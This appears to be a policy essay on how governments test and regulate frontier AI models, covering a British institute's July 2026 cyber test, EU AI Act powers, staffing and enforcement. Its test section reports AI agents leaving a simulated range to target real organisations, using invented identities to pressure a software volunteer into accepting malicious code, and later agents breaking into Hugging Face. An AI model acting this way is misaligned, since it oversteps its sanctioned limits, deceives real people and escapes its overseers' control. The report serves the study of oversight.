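Access affects how much a specialist's opinion is worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fifth of new models have a dangerous flaw and that every developer calls its model safe. The developer's assurance then tells officials nothing, and they should put the chance of a flaw at 20%. If a government team would find a flaw 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to

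0.2 × 0.3 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%.

If the developer allows so little time that the same team would find only a quarter of flaws, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw only to 16%. In the earlier worked example, a release was worth permitting if that chance was below 15%, so the first result would justify release and the second would not. A government with its own specialists can therefore defer less to the developer about what a model does, but how much less depends on what the developer lets them see.

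### The British test of July 2026

In late July 2026 AISI ran a routine test of how well AI agents could break into computers. The agents were asked to complete tasks, such as finding a protected piece of data, in simulated networks called cyber ranges. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave the agents access to the internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. Developers allow this because they treat AISI as a trusted partner.

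In some runs, agents went beyond the simulation and targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, gives the counts.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented identities to pressure the volunteer in charge, who refused to accept the code. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it thought several attempts had come close to succeeding.

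Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five, but this rate is a poor estimate of how often it would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and that agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. AISI also could not tell to what extent the agents believed they were still in a simulation.

The test still gave the British government information it could not have got by using the products on sale, because customers cannot switch off the filters. AISI also ran seven models on the same tasks and named the two that misbehaved, so a minister who read its report would know which developers to question. METR had tried to avoid such comparisons in its report on four companies earlier that year.

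The institute's mistakes show that public employees can overlook dangers too. The agents began acting against outsiders on 25 July, but nobody had set up live monitoring of the test. AISI noticed on 28 July only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. In some runs, staff had configured the task wrongly, so that success within the intended limits looked impossible to the agent. AISI admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Once staff noticed the problem, they stopped every run within an hour. AISI planned an outside review by METR, but the two were still discussing its scope.

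AISI said it was working with Anthropic and OpenAI to investigate further. Its public account includes no reply from either company. AISI could ask Anthropic for training records that might explain the behaviour of Mythos 5, but it could not require Anthropic to hand them over, to retrain the model, or to keep it off the market until someone had found the cause.

### How the EU wrote its rules

The European Union gave its officials legal powers through the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024. Legislators added the rules on general-purpose models late in the negotiations. All developers of such models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If a model could cause harm on a large scale, which the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also assess and reduce that risk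 and report serious incidents. The rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

These duties were too vague for a company to know exactly what to do, so the Act provided for a code of practice to fill in the details. Independent experts led nine months of drafting, with contributions from more than a thousand participants in industry, universities and civil society (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The code came out in July 2025.

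Signing the code is voluntary, but companies have to obey the Act either way. By 2026, 24 developers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI. Meta publicly refused. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission has said it will place more trust in companies that sign, while the others can expect more requests for information. Signing therefore has a practical benefit, provided the Commission does treat the two groups differently.

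Near the end of the drafting, critics complained that several leading American developers had privileged access to the process and too much influence on the text. Gardhouse and colleagues repeat the complaint, but they cite an article co-written by one of them, Amin Oueslati, so they do not independently confirm it.

The code leaves much to companies, which choose tests and safeguards that are "appropriate" or match the "state of the art" and justify their choices. Lobbying could explain this, but so could the lack of agreed methods for testing AI, which would have made detailed instructions hard to write and quickly outdated. Meta's refusal to sign is some evidence that the code requires more than at least one of the largest companies would have chosen for itself.

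Unlike American law on airliners, the Act also does not require official approval before a release. Companies that sign the code send the AI Office a general safety framework and a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. A company acting in good faith can send the report up to 15 working days late, so millions of people could use a model for three weeks before the regulator receives the main document about its dangers.

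### What the Commission can do

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. If its members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, they can send the office a formal alert, which it can investigate. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, of which the AI Office is part, has been able to

1. demand documents and information from a developer,
2. evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if needed, and
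3. require the developer to obey the law or reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out the last of these powers. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. California's attorney general can seek at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53.

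The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it evaluates a model or orders the company to act. If the company offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. This could put a safeguard in place much sooner than a legal fight would. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues end in vague assurances, other developers will conclude that the office does not want a confrontation.

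A recall would remove a model from the EU market, but the company could keep selling it elsewhere and keep training its successor. The Commission also needs help from national authorities to use physical force against an uncooperative company. Even so, few developers would want to lose customers in 27 countries, and the AI Office has more authority to stop developers than the British or American body.

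### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Office used its new powers within weeks of getting them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

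One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training material nor taken part in informal talks. Checking whether a company has published a document is fairly easy, and a new regulator can do a lot of it quickly, but judging whether a safety test was good enough takes much more expertise.

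The break-ins that summer gave the office a harder case. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the companies had volunteered documents but the office found them insufficient. The office received both companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, 18 weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

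In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal investigations to open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

#### Models that are still in testing

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model before its release. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market. On this view, the Commission could punish a developer after an escape but could not check the test's security beforehand.

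The Commission may have a better argument under Article 55. Although the Act exempts some research, this article requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce dangers from developing them as well as from selling them. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If courts agree, the AI Office could ask developers how they secure their tests without waiting for an incident. This reading fits the purpose of the law better, because an agent that escapes during training can do as much damage as one a customer has bought. But OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that a research exemption is of little use if it stops applying whenever research goes badly.

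### Pay and staff

Any government that wants to hire its own specialists has to compete with the companies it oversees. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for senior technical jobs, converted to dollars.

| Employer | Annual base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 |
| Leading developers' European offices | $241,000–$422,000, and over $724,000 for some jobs |

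The developers' figures are approximate because they come from websites that collect salary reports, and they leave out shares, which would widen the gap. But Britain's institute pays much more than the AI Office, so at least some of the AI Office's difficulty hiring comes from the Commission's pay rules. The Commission also recruits slowly and tries to balance nationalities, which has made it harder to fill jobs, including senior ones.

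Virkkunen replied to a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In July the Commission announced another 38 staff (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Even if all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have only about 80 people, fewer than the 100 wanted by the experts who led work on the code.

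The AI Office also needs computers to run large tests. Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for getting them, while AISI has priority access to Britain's national supercomputers. Renting capacity from a commercial provider could be a security risk when the tests involve an unreleased model.

#### Moving between government and developers

Specialists also move between governments and AI developers. Paul Christiano left Anthropic's trust to work for the American government, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead California's advisory group before he took a senior post at Anthropic. Such moves give governments people who know how a laboratory works. But an official who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to be lenient with it, as does an auditor who wants another contract. That hope could also make an evaluator more thorough, since finding flaws that a developer's own staff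 had missed might impress the developer.

A cooling-off rule would make officials wait before joining a company they had tested. It would reduce the temptation to go easy on a future employer, but it would also make the government job less attractive. Someone in the middle of AISI's pay range earns about $150,000 and could earn around $330,000 at a developer. If they had to spend a year without work, many would not join AISI. The government could pay their salary during that year. If evaluators typically stayed for three years, this would add about a third to the cost of employing them, which is small compared with the pay gap.

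Secondments are another way to get expertise, because a specialist can work for the government for a fixed time without giving up a better-paid career. They are risky if a developer lends the employee and expects them back, which is similar to the position of the Boeing employees who acted for the aviation regulator. A university is a safer lender. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor of computer science, as its lead scientific adviser. A government that borrows staff from a developer could at least keep them away from their employer's models and those of its rivals.

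### Access by agreement

AISI and the American centre share some of METR's weakness because they need a developer's consent to test its models. A company that dislikes a report can allow less time for testing before its next release, or refuse to switch off its filters. Congress could require access, as the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would for the Department of Energy, but had not done so by October 2026.

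Defenders of voluntary access can point out that it produced the August report, which named two developers' models. A company might also share more with a team of engineers than with a regulator who could fine it. A company would also find it harder to refuse a government than a small non-profit, because the government may be a large customer and can threaten to legislate.

These are good reasons to keep voluntary cooperation, but they do not show that a legal right to examine models would harm it. The AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI for documents informally before it sent binding requests. Because it had a legal right to fall back on, it could insist when the documents proved inadequate.

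### Political control

Elected politicians can change what a public tester works on, and they should be able to, because they have the mandate. But they could use this power to stop work whose results they do not want to hear. President Trump's revocation of his predecessor's order on AI safety shows how quickly priorities set by executive order can change.

The institutes' names also reflect different priorities, though a name is weak evidence of what an institute does. Canada and Singapore have AI safety institutes, while Britain has an AI security institute and the US has a centre for AI standards and innovation. Their international network has dropped "safety institutes" from its name. Yet the August report from AISI, the British institute, was about agents acting beyond human instructions, a central concern of AI safety.

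An institute would be harder to redirect if a law set its duties and required it to publish its findings. Politicians could still change the law, but they would have to do so openly. The EU changed its law this way in 2026, postponing its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as some uses in education, to December 2027 and August 2028. It kept the August 2026 date for enforcing its rules on general-purpose models.

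The AI Office has a different political problem because it is part of the Commission, which also conducts the EU's trade policy. Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal investigations could increase tensions with his government. The office both enforces the rules and promotes innovation in European AI. If the Commission delayed a case, outsiders could not easily tell whether officials needed more evidence or wanted to avoid a trade dispute. They would be less likely to suspect a trade motive if an agency with its own board and budget enforced the rules.

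### Slow procedures

The Commission usually gives companies time to answer before it acts. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened cases against several platforms soon after that law applied to them, but none of those cases led to a fine in the first year. If the AI Office works at that speed, a developer could release several new models before the office reaches a decision about an old one.

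Part of this delay protects companies from arbitrary decisions. An accused company may have a good answer, as Anthropic did in the Pentagon case, and one that faces a fine of billions of euros or the loss of its European customers has a strong claim to a hearing. But a hearing takes weeks or months, and AI agents can break into a computer in hours. The AI Office could save some time by regularly requesting the same information from every major developer, so that it already has some of what it needs when an incident occurs.

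### Sharing the work

Britain pays its testers more than the EU does and has priority access to large computers, while the EU has the legal right to examine models. Both already belong to a network of public evaluators that also includes the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, Kenya and France. In 2026 the network finished its first guidance on good practice, which covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities and keep records that let others compare results, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

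Shared methods would help smaller institutes most, since they lack the resources to design every test themselves. The AI Office could also use AISI's tests on models that a company had to hand over, though confidentiality rules might prevent it from sharing the results with AISI. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should withhold details of dangerous tests even when they explain their methods.

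Pooling also makes the teams' mistakes less independent. If three teams each missed 30% of flaws and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss the same flaw only about 3% of the time (0.3³), but a fault in a shared test could mislead all of them. AISI's wrongly configured tasks show that such faults occur even in a well-equipped institute. The members could share basic tests and records but have at least two teams separately design tests for the most dangerous abilities.
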